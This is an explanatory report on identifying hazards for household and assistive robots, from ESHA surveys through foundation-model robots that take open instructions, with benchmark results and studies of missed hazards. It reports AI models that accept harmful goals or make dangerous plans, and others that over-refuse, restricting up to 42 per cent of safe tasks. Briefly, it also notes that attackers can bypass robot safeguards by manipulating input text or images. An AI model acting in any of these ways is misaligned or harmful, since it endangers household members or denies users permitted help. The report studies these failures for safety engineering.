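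The worksheet also shows the limits of one student's knowledge. In ISO 12100's order of risk reduction, a baby gate is a safeguard and a warning sign is information for use, so neither belongs under inherent safety. An accelerometer would be a more obvious way to detect a fall than a compass. More seriously, the row omits the risk that a resident with a hand on the robot might follow it over the edge, which someone who worked with frail people would probably have thought of. Dogramadzi and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might challenge some of the student's assumptions.

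Building a care home without stairs would remove the hazard, in the same way that factories prepare the environment for their robots. But few families would move to a bungalow to accommodate a robot.

### What the trials showed

The staircase study was the largest of three early trials. The other two took place at a workshop in September 2011, where researchers from a European robotics project tried ESHA after a short tutorial.

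Four of them spent less than two hours analysing the robot waiter again. They considered spilt liquid and broken glass on the floor, which could make the robot slip, and a doorstep, which could make it fall on someone. Earlier sessions had tended to miss such encounters with the environment. But the group needed help from the method's developers to finish the survey, and left the column for details of the failure blank. In one workshop session, participants jumped between rows, which made it easier to overlook something.

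Another group considered a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. To deal with vertical drops, they suggested sensors high on the robot, hooks on its back to catch the edge, and an explosive bolt to anchor it. None of the researchers or supervisors knew enough about rescue work to be confident that they had found the right hazards.

Participants in the trials reported that ESHA made them think of issues they might otherwise have missed. But no comparison group spent the same two hours using another method, and nobody had an independent list of hazards to check the results against. The trials therefore show that people can use ESHA, but they don't measure how many hazards it misses.

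The student's study went further, but it was largely one person's work. The student listed the contents of a care home by brainstorming, without surveying one, and filled in worksheets for only some of the items. Dogramadzi and colleagues therefore consider the list unsuitable as a basis for a commercial product. They recommend using a team that knows the setting well, and note that most people know a lot about homes. That knowledge helps identify hazards such as cables and cats, but it did not reveal the case of a resident who has a hand on the robot as it falls.

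They planned to test whether the method was as comprehensive as claimed by fully analysing one application. Seven years later, Harper and Caleb-Solly reported that they had still applied ESHA only to small or partial problems. Feedback from further workshops was generally positive, but most participants were robotics researchers and students, and few were safety practitioners.

### Can the guide words cover everything?

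Harper and Caleb-Solly also acknowledge that nobody had derived the guide words from first principles or proved them complete. They want a stronger basis partly so that a developer can defend its hazard analysis in court.

One approach starts from the premise that in an unbounded environment, only the robot's own boundary allows a logically complete description. An analyst can list everything inside a factory cell, but not everything that might appear in a café, where anyone may bring in something new. The robot's boundary is where the world reaches its sensors. The number of possible objects is unlimited, but the analyst may be able to divide the images they produce there into a few types that together cover every case.

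This has a drawback, because an object's image may reveal little about the danger. Hot and cold coffee look alike to an ordinary camera, and a clean glass door may not show up at all. Analysts can put the door under "surfaces", but only if they think of it. The robot can also hurt someone it never detects, such as a person behind the door.

To replace the informal guide words, Harper and Caleb-Solly turned to ontology, the philosophical study of what kinds of things exist. In computing, an ontology is a formal classification of things and the relations between them. They wanted categories that leave nothing out and don't overlap, and they needed a way to describe how parts make up a whole, how events cause one another, and where boundaries lie. The centre line of a road, for example, is a boundary only by convention, but drivers behave differently on either side of it.

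None of the ontologies they examined met all their requirements, so they chose the Unified Foundational Ontology, which came closest. Its main division is between things that persist through time, such as a cup, and things that unfold over time, such as a delivery. They considered this division incomplete and proposed adding two categories from the work of the philosopher Eddy Zemach.

The plan has three layers. The foundation defines the most basic kinds of thing, the middle layer covers a domain such as road transport, and the top layer covers an application such as driverless cars. Harper and Caleb-Solly expect to complete the foundation, but think gaps may appear in the upper two layers. An analyst can list junctions, bends and straight sections, but not every road that someone could build from them, and a list of every possible kitchen would be just as hard to finish.

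They argue that analysts could at least use the ontology to find the gaps. An analyst who knows that the list of kitchens is incomplete, for example, can ask for more tests in kitchens. But in 2021 the ontology was still a proposal, and an analyst couldn't learn from even a complete set of basic categories that marbles are dangerous on a staircase.

### Later uses on roads and at sea

By 2021, the Bristol researchers were using ESHA to choose test scenarios for a driverless road vehicle. They surveyed its route for possible encounters and planned to recreate them in a simulator. They were also trying the method on robots that assist people with complex care needs. Harper and Caleb-Solly suggest that a survey could also help developers check machine learning training data. For example, if the survey lists guide dogs but the training images contain none, the developers can add some.

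Bolbot, Theotokatos and Wennersberg (2022), in *A method to identify and rank objects and hazardous interactions*, adapted ESHA for a hypothetical autonomous cargo ship, an unmanned vessel about 75 metres long that delivers feed to fish farms off Norway. Shapes mattered less at sea, so they classified objects as on the water, beneath it, above it or on shore. They also wrote specific questions for the ship's operator, such as what types of ship the vessel meets and how often.

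The operator's answers revealed things missing from the radio identification data that ships broadcast. Kayaks and water scooters don't have to carry a transmitter, and military ships may switch theirs off. The survey also included floating timber and the possibility of a plastic bag blowing in front of a camera. This is better evidence than the Bristol workshops provide, because the researchers compared the results with another source. But the radio data cover only ships and buoys, so almost any careful interview would have added something.

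Bolbot and colleagues also ranked the encounters. They scored frequency from 1 (about once a year or less) to 5 (tens of times a day), and severity from 1 to 5. Each step on either scale represents roughly a tenfold increase, so adding the two scores is like multiplying frequency by severity. Small boats had the highest total, 9, with 4 for frequency and 5 for severity. People in the water scored only 5 in total because few swim in such cold seas.

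These scores would need careful interpretation in a home. An encounter with a resident whom the robot passes tens of times a day and might slightly bruise would score 5 + 1 = 6. An encounter with a grandchild who visits once a month and might be seriously injured would rank lower, at 2 + 3 = 5. Bolbot and colleagues use the total only to decide which encounters need most attention in the design, and say that it isn't a measure of safety.

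The interviews worked because the ship had a known route and an operator familiar with it. A household robot could ask its owner similar questions during setup about stairs, pets and visiting children. The answers would help, but they would go out of date when the family got a puppy or a baby learned to crawl.

### When the survey becomes too large

Dogramadzi and colleagues believe ESHA can support a manufacturer's claim to have taken all reasonable steps to identify the hazards of a simple robot that performs a few tasks in predictable places. They expect the number of non-mission interactions to grow so quickly with more tasks and environments that finding them all by hand becomes "prohibitively expensive". They conclude that a more sophisticated robot would have to identify new features of its environment while it works.

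They don't estimate how much work this would take, but the student's care home list allows a rough estimate. It contains about 70 kinds of thing, and each encounter can fail in three ways, so a robot with one job has 210 cases. A robot with 500 household tasks would have 105,000, because a cat underfoot is a different hazard when the robot is carrying hot oil than when it is carrying a pillow. At the MIRAS analyst's pace of about 2,000 deviations a month, one person would need a little over four years to analyse them all.

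The total rises sharply if the analyst also considers pairs of things that the robot meets together, such as a cat that makes it swerve towards a toddler. Seventy kinds of thing form 2,415 pairs, or about 1.2 million combinations with the 500 tasks, before counting the ways each could fail. One person would need about 50 years to analyse them. Software could discard many harmless combinations, but somebody would have to decide what counts as harmless.

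ESHA's developers had hoped to keep the robot's mission from influencing the survey of its surroundings, but the workshop showed that analysts need at least a general description of what the robot will be doing. Without one, they couldn't tell which situations in the environment were relevant.

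## Open instructions: when the task itself is unknown in advance

Robot makers are finding it harder to tell analysts, even in general terms, what a robot will do. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 438 articles and describes a move from robots built for one fixed task to general-purpose robots that interpret ordinary language. These robots rely on foundation models, large neural networks that learn from huge collections of text and images and that engineers can adapt to many jobs.

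The trouble this causes for hazard analysis follows from three premises:

1. Risk assessment, HAZOP, STPA and ESHA all start from a description of the task that someone writes before the robot goes into use.
2. A robot that accepts open instructions has no such description.
3. Some serious harms depend on what the task is.

It follows that these methods can't find those harms in advance.

An analyst who guesses that somebody will ask for hot coffee can analyse that request with any of the methods, but the methods don't include a way to work out which requests to guess. A manufacturer can still analyse in the ordinary way the hazards a household robot has whatever it is doing, such as a battery fire or an elbow joint that pinches fingers.

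### Updating the analysis after sale

Hazard analysis can continue after the robot leaves the factory. OSHA already has employers review their analyses when the work changes. If a household robot is online, its manufacturer could collect unfamiliar requests, analyse them and send every robot a new rule by the next morning. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping safeguards separate from the robot's main model, partly so that engineers can update them as requirements change.

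Updates would prevent many repeat accidents, but not the first accident of each kind. If one robot scalds a toddler, the manufacturer can stop all the others from handing hot drinks to small children.

Overnight analysis would also need a lot of staff. Suppose 100,000 robots each receive 20 instructions a day, and one instruction in a thousand is unlike any that the manufacturer has analysed, which makes 2,000 new tasks a day. The MIRAS analyst covered about one use case per working day, so the manufacturer would need some 2,000 analysts to keep up, at least until novel requests became rarer. Each robot would also have to refuse its new task until the morning, even if the task was urgent, such as taking a pan off the stove.

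The objection would hold if the analysis took place between the instruction and the robot's first movement. At that point, usually only the robot's own software is available to do the analysis, and this would be run-time hazard analysis rather than an assessment made before use.

### A fixed list of skills

A manufacturer might reply that it has a complete description of what its robot can do. Kim and colleagues describe early systems in which the language model could only choose from a finite library of skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. These systems turn the request "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a short sequence of those skills. Engineers can test every skill in the library.

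Testing the skills is worthwhile, but whether a skill is safe depends on what the robot uses it for, as with the basic commands in an STPA table. Kim and colleagues call the tasks and settings of such robots "compositional and effectively unbounded", meaning that people can keep combining a limited set of actions and objects in new ways. They conclude that nobody can specify or test every task and setting beforehand.

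The manufacturer could permanently remove some hazards by leaving dangerous skills, such as lighting a burner, out of the library. But it can hardly leave out "put this object there", and a robot with that skill can create a suffocation hazard by putting a pillow in a baby's cot. Some newer robots have no skill library to restrict, because their vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements.

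### Harm without force

The harms that depend on the task may be mostly minor. A slow, weak, padded robot that meets the contact limits for collaborative robots is unlikely to break anyone's skull, whatever its owner asks it to do. If force and speed limits prevented nearly all serious injuries, a manufacturer could accept some uncertainty about the rest.

A robot's low force is poor evidence that any harm it causes will be minor. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) cites National Safety Council figures of 62 million injuries and nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the United States in 2023. More than half of such deaths typically happen at home, and the leading causes are falls, poisoning, burns, choking and drowning. A robot could contribute to any of these without pushing anyone, for example by running a bath, fetching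 the wrong tablets or leaving a toy on the stairs. The figures describe accidents among people, so they don't predict how many deaths robots would cause.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define semantic safety as the many common-sense safety constraints in open, unstructured settings that are "hard to exhaustively enumerate". Force limits don't cover these constraints. Their examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove, not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, and not pointing a knife at a person. Kim and colleagues similarly say that a filter on the robot's movements can't detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular context.

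The danger might still lie in the home rather than the task, in which case a good enough survey of the home would find it. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. It tested how well AI models respond to instructions in scenes that may contain hazards, and paired most of its single images with several different instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made a fully correct decision in 50.3 per cent of cases when given both the image and the instruction, 32.3 per cent with the instruction alone, and 13.2 per cent with the image alone.

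The model given only an image is much like an analyst who has surveyed a kitchen without knowing what the robot will do there. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the test requires a suitable next action and nobody can choose one for an unknown task. But an analyst planning safeguards must also choose them without knowing the task.

### From a peanut biscuit to chlorine gas

The simplest kind of task-dependent harm occurs when the robot correctly carries out a harmful request. For example, a grandfather might ask it to give his granddaughter a peanut biscuit without knowing that she is allergic. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) lists ignorance, misstatement and ill intent as reasons people might ask a robot for something harmful. The grandfather's request comes from ignorance. Someone who says "bleach"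 when they mean "vinegar" has misspoken, and someone who knows about the allergy and asks anyway may intend the harm.

A normally harmless action can also be dangerous when it involves the wrong object or person. Sermanet and colleagues reproduce a hospital record about a ten-year-old girl whose mother meant to give her a liquid but gave her a teaspoon of synthetic dye instead. A robot that confused two bottles could make the same mistake by filling a spoon and holding it out. A HAZOP team would quickly find this case with the guide words "other than" if it knew that the robot would be giving children liquids from a spoon.

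Sometimes the harm comes after the robot has finished. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." A robot that puts the knife on the table follows the instruction but leaves a dangerous state behind. Putting the knife in a drawer and closing it also satisfies the instruction, and keeps the knife away from the child.

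Such leftovers are common in the simulated homes in *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026). Each scene contains 12 potential hazards on average, and about seven of them concern the state of the home after the task, such as a burner left on. Some of the seven are mild, like an open cupboard.

Finally, a sequence of steps can be dangerous even if each step is safe alone. Suppose a mother asks the robot to pour bleach into the toilet and leave it to soak. An hour later, her son asks it to treat the same toilet with an acidic limescale remover. Either product is fairly safe by itself, but together they release chlorine gas. An analyst who checked the two instructions separately would approve both. Farag and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a metal spoon in a bowl is harmless until the robot puts the bowl in the microwave and turns it on.

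These categories overlap, since the bleach is also a dangerous state left behind, but they are still useful to an analyst because each calls for different information. In the peanut case, the robot needs to know about the recipient. In the dye case, it needs a reliable way to tell bottles apart, and in the knife case, it has to guess who will come into the room later. In the bleach case, it needs a record of what it did an hour ago.

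### Three million combinations

An invented example gives a sense of how quickly the cases multiply. Suppose a robot can perform 50 actions on 300 objects in 20 places, and the people present can be in any of 10 states, such as asleep, holding a baby or playing on the floor:

50 × 300 × 20 × 10 = 3,000,000 combinations

The MIRAS analyst considered about 1,000 deviations in half a month. At that rate, a person would need 125 years to consider one deviation per combination.

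The inputs are guesses, and the total could be too high or too low. It includes many combinations that are absurd, such as ironing a fish tank, and many that are interchangeable, because it rarely matters whether a mug is red or blue. But it leaves out temperatures, quantities, allergies and the time of day.

A large manufacturer could complete 125 person-years of analysis by hiring 125 analysts for a year. The work becomes infeasible if the analysts must also consider sequences of tasks. Checking every ordered pair, to catch cases like the bleach and the limescale remover, would mean analysing nine trillion pairs and take about 375 million person-years.

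An analyst would group the cases in such a list into classes and analyse each class once. CAPSafe shows how much work this can save. Farag and colleagues wrote 41 hazard causes, each combining an action with certain kinds of object and certain properties. The cause "wipe hot stove burner", for instance, applies to any hot burner and any cloth the robot might use. Applied to 181 simulated home environments, the 41 causes generated 732,370 pairs of an action and an environment, some safe and some unsafe. Each cause generated about 18,000 pairs on average, and an analyst could study all 41 causes in weeks.

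But the researchers began with the causes and used them to generate the pairs, so every pair was bound to fit a cause. The exercise shows that a short list of rules can cover many cases, but not that 41 rules cover the hazards of a real home. Farag and colleagues acknowledge that their list may omit rare hazards from uncommon situations.

Grouping also requires the analyst to know which similarities matter. For a robot tidying the living room, a cushion, a blanket and a soft toy can go in one class because none will hurt anyone if dropped. But all three can burn if left on a stove, or suffocate a newborn if left in a cot. A robot making a salad can treat grapes and raspberries alike as soft fruit, but a robot serving a toddler can't, because a whole grape can block the child's airway. The useful classes depend on the task, so the analyst needs some tasks in mind before defining the classes.

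Sermanet and colleagues give an example in which the action and the object stay the same but the task differs. Picking up a chainsaw to cut through a table leg may be right for a robot demolishing a wooden structure, but it is wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

Accident records can help analysts choose their classes. To build ASIMOV, a collection of safety tests for robot software, Sermanet and colleagues used records of 338,265 injuries from 2023, which the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System gathered from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. A language model turned the records into scenarios written from the injured person's point of view, each with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scenario, a person slices carrots on a mandoline, and the unsafe action is forgetting to use the guard.

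This is a better starting point than brainstorming, because few analysts would have thought of the teaspoon of dye. A manufacturer that addressed the most common injuries first would probably prevent much of the harm. But the records describe accidents that people have without robots, so they miss hazards that robots introduce. For example, a robot whose gripper has no temperature sensor will carry a scalding cup to whoever asked for it, whereas a person would feel the heat and put the cup down.

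### Do robots accept dangerous instructions?

In early tests of language models in this role, Azeem and colleagues asked models to rate harmful requests for a robot as acceptable or unacceptable and as feasible or infeasible. The models approved some dangerous, violent and unlawful requests, including taking away people's mobility aids. Every model failed, but the standard was deliberately strict. A model failed if it rated a single harmful request as acceptable, just as engineers would ground a new aircraft if one critical part broke in an early test. The result therefore doesn't show how often a robot would comply with harmful requests.

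SafeAgentBench (2024) is a set of 750 simulated household tasks. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 450 of the tasks were hazardous, and the systems tested rejected only 5 to 10 per cent of the hazardous instructions. Some instructions stated the dangerous action directly. For example, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) quotes one that told the robot to put bread on the stove and turn it on.

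Those scores are now history for the best models. Cui and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,632 decisions, of which 1,092 involved a single image and 540 involved a sequence of two to eight video frames. A model could carry out the task, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call for a person. To get a decision completely right, it had to choose the correct response, identify the risk where there was one, and propose a workable next step. These are some of the results for the sequences:

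| Model | Harmful goals accepted | Safe tasks restricted | Decisions completely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 42.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 26.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.1% | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 60.8% | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 83.5% | 1.8% | 9.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, almost never agreed to openly harmful goals, while the last two models in the table, which are designed for robots, agreed to most of them. As Jindal and colleagues point out, robots typically need models small and fast enough to run on the machine itself. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that its robot will be as cautious as the best model on the market.

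A model can also be too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, questioned or otherwise restricted 42 per cent of the tasks it could simply have carried out. An owner whose robot did that would soon look for a way to switch the checks off.

Recognising a risk didn't always lead to an adequate plan for handling it. When a sequence called for precautions and GPT-6 Astra both chose to take them and correctly explained the danger, its plan was still inadequate in 27.1 per cent of cases.

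The scenes came from video generation software because staging such accidents with real robots would be dangerous. Another AI model judged the explanations and plans. Some of the answer key is also open to dispute. Three further experts labelled a sample of the tasks without seeing the key, and their majority verdict matched it for 94 per cent of the single images and 92 per cent of the sequences.

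### Dangerous plans for harmless requests

Refusing harmful goals doesn't help with the knife on the table, where the request is innocent but the robot could carry it out dangerously. Zhang and colleagues built a set of 12,279 planning tasks to test whether models avoid such dangers. Each task lists the objects, the permitted actions and relevant facts, such as that a child is near the table, but doesn't mention that a knife there would be dangerous. The model writes a plan, and a program uses fixed rules to check whether the plan reaches the goal and whether it triggers a danger.

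The study tested 23 models on its 1,044 hardest tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a workable plan for only 0.4 per cent of the tasks, but more than 28 per cent of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 was the safest, but about one in five of its workable plans still triggered a danger. Among the 18 openly published models, larger ones planned far better than smaller ones but were only slightly better at avoiding danger.

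The researchers tested the models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better. They chose these tasks because a panel of seven models had found them difficult, so the rates are higher than they would be for a typical chore. In one respect the test is easier than real use, because it tells the model that a child is near the table, which a real robot would have to notice for itself.

Farag and colleagues tested models on single actions and on whole tasks. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, correctly judged 92.6 per cent of single actions as safe or unsafe. When it planned complete chores, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast, only about half of its plans avoided every hazard. They conclude that models struggle to maintain safety over long sequences of actions.

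Compounding errors may explain part of the gap. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8 per cent of the unsafe single actions. If its misses were independent, it would recognise 12 hazards in a row only 36 per cent of the time. A household robot will face many more than 12 hazards in a week, so an accuracy that looks high for one action may be poor for a robot that works every day.

Gemini 3 Pro did best at completing the chores safely, succeeding in 35.8 per cent of them with ordinary examples and in 78.2 per cent when it also had examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a chance to revise its plan. But the guidelines summarised the hazards in the test, which somebody had listed beforehand. A manufacturer can't complete that list for open instructions, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how the model would handle unlisted hazards.

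Every test of this kind is limited to hazards that researchers, their software or hospital records have already identified. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, adds that simulators reset the scene after each attempt, so they don't show whether a robot could recover from a physical mistake.

### Who is giving the instruction?

In a factory, the employer decides who may operate the robot. A household robot that responds to speech may take instructions from anyone it can hear, so the person giving the instruction becomes another unknown.

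The hazard of a request can depend on who makes it. "Run me a bath" is an ordinary request from an adult, but if a four-year-old says it while the parents are asleep, the robot may create a drowning hazard by obeying. Jindal and colleagues describe a real case in which a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A child who can't reach or open such a case could ask a robot for the pills and call them sweets.

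Adult visitors can judge ordinary risks, but they don't know the household. A friend minding the children may ask the robot to make them a snack, unaware that one has an allergy, or to open the back door, unaware that the toddler has learned to get to the pond. The robot may have more information about the home than the person instructing it, so it can't treat a confident adult voice as evidence that the request is safe.

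An attacker may not need to enter the house. Kim and colleagues describe how attackers can bypass a robot's safeguards by manipulating the text it receives or what its cameras capture. An intruder in a factory's network might have to alter a safety setting, which a checksum could reveal, but an attacker who can give instructions to a household robot may not need to alter anything. The robot could unlock a door or turn on the gas while moving at its normal speed, with all its safety functions working.

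If the manufacturer distinguishes only five kinds of speaker (say, the owner, another adult in the household, a child, a visitor and an attacker), the three million combinations become 15 million. The manufacturer could reduce the number by having the robot accept instructions only from registered adults. That would prevent the four-year-old from having the robot run a bath, but it would also prevent a child from sending the robot for help when a parent has collapsed.

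Registration doesn't protect people from the registered adults. Azeem and colleagues cite research on how abusive partners could use a robot, in the room or remotely, to injure, intimidate or watch someone. The abuser may own the robot and be entitled to use it, while the person at risk may have no account and the robot may ignore their instructions.

Even well-meaning people can disagree, and Kim and colleagues note that homes with several people can produce conflicting demands. For example, a man who has trouble walking might ask the robot to bring his walking frame after his daughter has told it to leave the frame upstairs. She may be worried because he fell yesterday, or she may be trying to keep him in his chair. Her instruction is the same in both cases, and the robot has to decide whether to fetch the frame.

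## Completeness and foreseeability: what a manufacturer can claim

A manufacturer that sells a robot without being able to analyse every request will have to justify that decision to regulators, insurers and perhaps a court. Safety engineers usually do this with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

Most of the argument in a safety case starts from the hazard list. For the hazard "the robot spills a hot drink on someone", the manufacturer might describe a speed limit and a check for a lid, then attach the results of 2,000 test deliveries. Harper and Caleb-Solly explain that once engineers have identified a hazard, they introduce measures against it and must then validate them. If the engineers miss a hazard, they have no measure to validate, but the rest of the safety case looks just as convincing.

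### Every type of hazard, or every instance

Harper and Caleb-Solly want an analyst to be able to show that a survey covers every category of thing a robot might meet, even if nobody can show that it covers every instance. A manufacturer could make a similar claim about hazards. An annex to ISO 12100 lists broad types, such as mechanical, electrical and thermal, and a team could discuss each in an afternoon.

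The value of a manufacturer's claim to have considered a type of hazard depends on whether one measure works for every instance of that type. Padding and a force limit deal with nearly all the ways a slow arm could bump into someone, so the engineers don't have to imagine each collision. No similarly general measure prevents burns. A lid makes coffee safer, but it doesn't help with socks drying on a heater or a pan handle sticking out over the edge of the hob. The manufacturer can truthfully say that it considered thermal hazards and still have no protection against most of them.

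### How many hazards do trained teams miss?

Researchers had an unusual chance to count missed hazards when two firms competed for a British Ministry of Defence contract. Both firms were designing equipment for a land vehicle to the same user requirements and safety standard, and their teams looked for hazards using HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports what independent safety auditors found when they matched the two hazard lists midway through the assessment phase and again at the end.

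| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total, including those both missed | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The estimated total comes from capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. They tag and release some fish, catch a second batch, and see what share of it carries tags. Midway through the phase, contractor 1 had found 22 of the 33 hazards on contractor 2's list, or two thirds. If it had also found two thirds of all the hazards, then its list of 45 implies a total of 67.5, and together the teams had missed about 11. By the end, each team had found an estimated 85 to 88 per cent, and together they had missed only about one hazard.

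A manufacturer could use this calculation to decide when to stop searching for hazards, if it pays for two independent teams. But the calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams list the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, their lists overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. Different auditors made the two comparisons, so more generous matching may explain some of the improvement.

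Different designs explained some of the gaps between the lists. Even so, only one team listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. The teams agreed on the severity of only 23 of the 35 hazards both had listed by the end. For two hazards, one team chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic".

Researchers can also compare hazard studies with real accidents. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank. They judged that analysts using HAZOP and three other methods would have identified 55 per cent of the contributing factors overall, with 66 per cent for physical factors, 49 per cent for human ones and 33 per cent for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and mistaken diagnoses of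 the plant's condition were the hardest to identify. These percentages depend on the evaluators' judgement. Accidents are also a harsh test, because plants have already prevented some of the accidents their analysts foresaw.

Hospital teams could miss quite ordinary hazards. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compares the failures that teams had predicted for two antibiotics with incidents that staff later reported. It found that 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59 per cent) were of types the teams had identified. Seven of the nine they missed involved omitted doses, which a HAZOP team would expect to find with the guide word "no".

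*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two workshops at a service for patients who take blood thinners. The two groups of five had matching professional backgrounds and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group answered "what if" questions for two hours and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis and listed 72. Fewer than half the risks on each list appeared on the other, and neither list overlapped much with the risks the service already knew about from investigations and staff interviews. The groups differed in members, time and method, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference in results. But a manager who had run only one workshop would have missed many risks in a service the participants knew well.

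*Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* reports that the highest hazard identification level was 89.9 per cent on a nuclear project, 72.8 per cent on a railway project and 66.5 per cent on a third project. At most 6.7 per cent of the written job plans included every hazard they should have.

There is less evidence on STPA. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, including two STPA analyses of the same model of radiotherapy machine. One group of analysts listed 144 unsafe control actions and 385 causal scenarios, and the other listed 110 and 254. The second group may have missed some or defined the system more narrowly. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right or how many entries the two lists share.

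These studies differ too much to give a single miss rate, and some of their results are good. But the teams were examining defence equipment, a clinic or a building site, and someone could tell them what the work was.

### One robot that helps people dress

In *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021) tried to cover the hazards of a single household task, in which a two-armed robot helps someone put on a jacket, a surgical gown or shoes. One researcher analysed the hazards, and another assessed what the analysis had missed.

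For the robot's own errors, the researcher drew a flowchart of the software and applied guide words to each of its 20 steps. This gave 105 hazards, including snagged garments and misread sensors. An STPA study of the user's errors gave another 41, such as losing balance while an arm is in a sleeve. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues also question the emergency stop, a remedy that safety standards often recommend. Stopping is sensible when a factory robot touches a worker, but a robot that freezes while dressing someone or helping them keep their balance may hurt them.

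The 146 entries still left gaps. The analysis treated relatives and pets mainly as possible distractions for the user and omitted the harm the robot could do to them. It also included little about effects that build up over months, such as a person becoming dependent on help they didn't need. An engineer might not recognise that danger without a clinician's advice.

A larger team with a nurse and an environmental survey would probably have closed some of these gaps, so the study can't show that full coverage is impossible. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues recommend bringing in other disciplines, but warn that adding each user's health, the people nearby and the timing of every movement could produce more combinations than engineers can examine by hand. They conclude that no existing technique comprehensively covers the risks of physically assistive robots in such complex settings.

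### Searching with a simulated person

Software can try many more combinations than a person. Huck and colleagues used a virtual human to find flaws planted in factory cells, and it could attempt 320 short sequences of movement in each test run. They present the search as an addition to hazard analysis, and a person still has to decide whether each dangerous situation it produces could happen in reality.

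*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. A learning program controlled a simulated worker and received rewards for causing dangerous encounters. In one collision, the worker got through a gap between the areas the robot's laser scanners covered. An engineer reading a specification could easily overlook that gap.

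The better of two versions of the program produced more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 configurations. Without the scanners, every search method found all eight types of collision the researchers had defined. With the scanners, there were nine possible types, and no method found more than eight from any starting position. Some types may be impossible from some positions, but the result also suggests that searches generally have to run longer when good safeguards make the remaining accidents rarer.

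The reward can also misdirect the search. One version of the program earned a small reward for every moment the worker spent near the moving robot, so it could build up a score without causing a collision. The researchers could correct this because they knew they were looking for collisions.

A household simulator could help a manufacturer in the same way, for example by finding an unexpected way the robot could run over a sleeping dog. The engineers would first have to define running over a dog as a failure. If they hadn't thought of nut allergies, the software wouldn't record an accident however many times the simulated granddaughter ate the peanut biscuit.

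### What a risk figure leaves out

A manufacturer might prefer to state a number, such as no more than one serious injury in 10 million hours of use. To check whether the robot meets this target, engineers estimate how often each hazard would seriously injure someone and add the estimates. Suppose they list 20 hazards and reduce each to one serious injury in 250 million hours. The total is one in 12.5 million hours, which meets the target.

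Suppose they missed a hazard that injures someone once in 2 million hours. The true total is then 5.8 injuries in 10 million hours, nearly six times the target. More precise estimates for the 20 known hazards would not reveal the error. The missed hazard may well cause more injuries than any other, because nobody has fitted a safeguard against it.

Harper and Caleb-Solly point out that missing hazards also distort the design. Engineers work backwards from an overall target to decide how reliable each safety function must be. If they divide the permitted risk among 20 hazards when there are 21, they allow too much risk for each, and the robot is less reliable than the target requires.

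### Thirty million hours without a failure

Testing the whole robot can reveal hazards missing from the list, since they can still injure someone during a trial, but the length of trial required makes this difficult.

Suppose dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10 million hours, the manufacturer needs enough failure-free hours that a robot at exactly that rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of getting through them:

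T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 × 10,000,000 = 30 million hours

A thousand robots working eight hours a day accumulate 2.92 million hours a year, so the trial takes a little over ten years. One dangerous failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, or 16 years. The target is not overly strict, since a million robots that just met it would still have about 290 dangerous failures a year in total.

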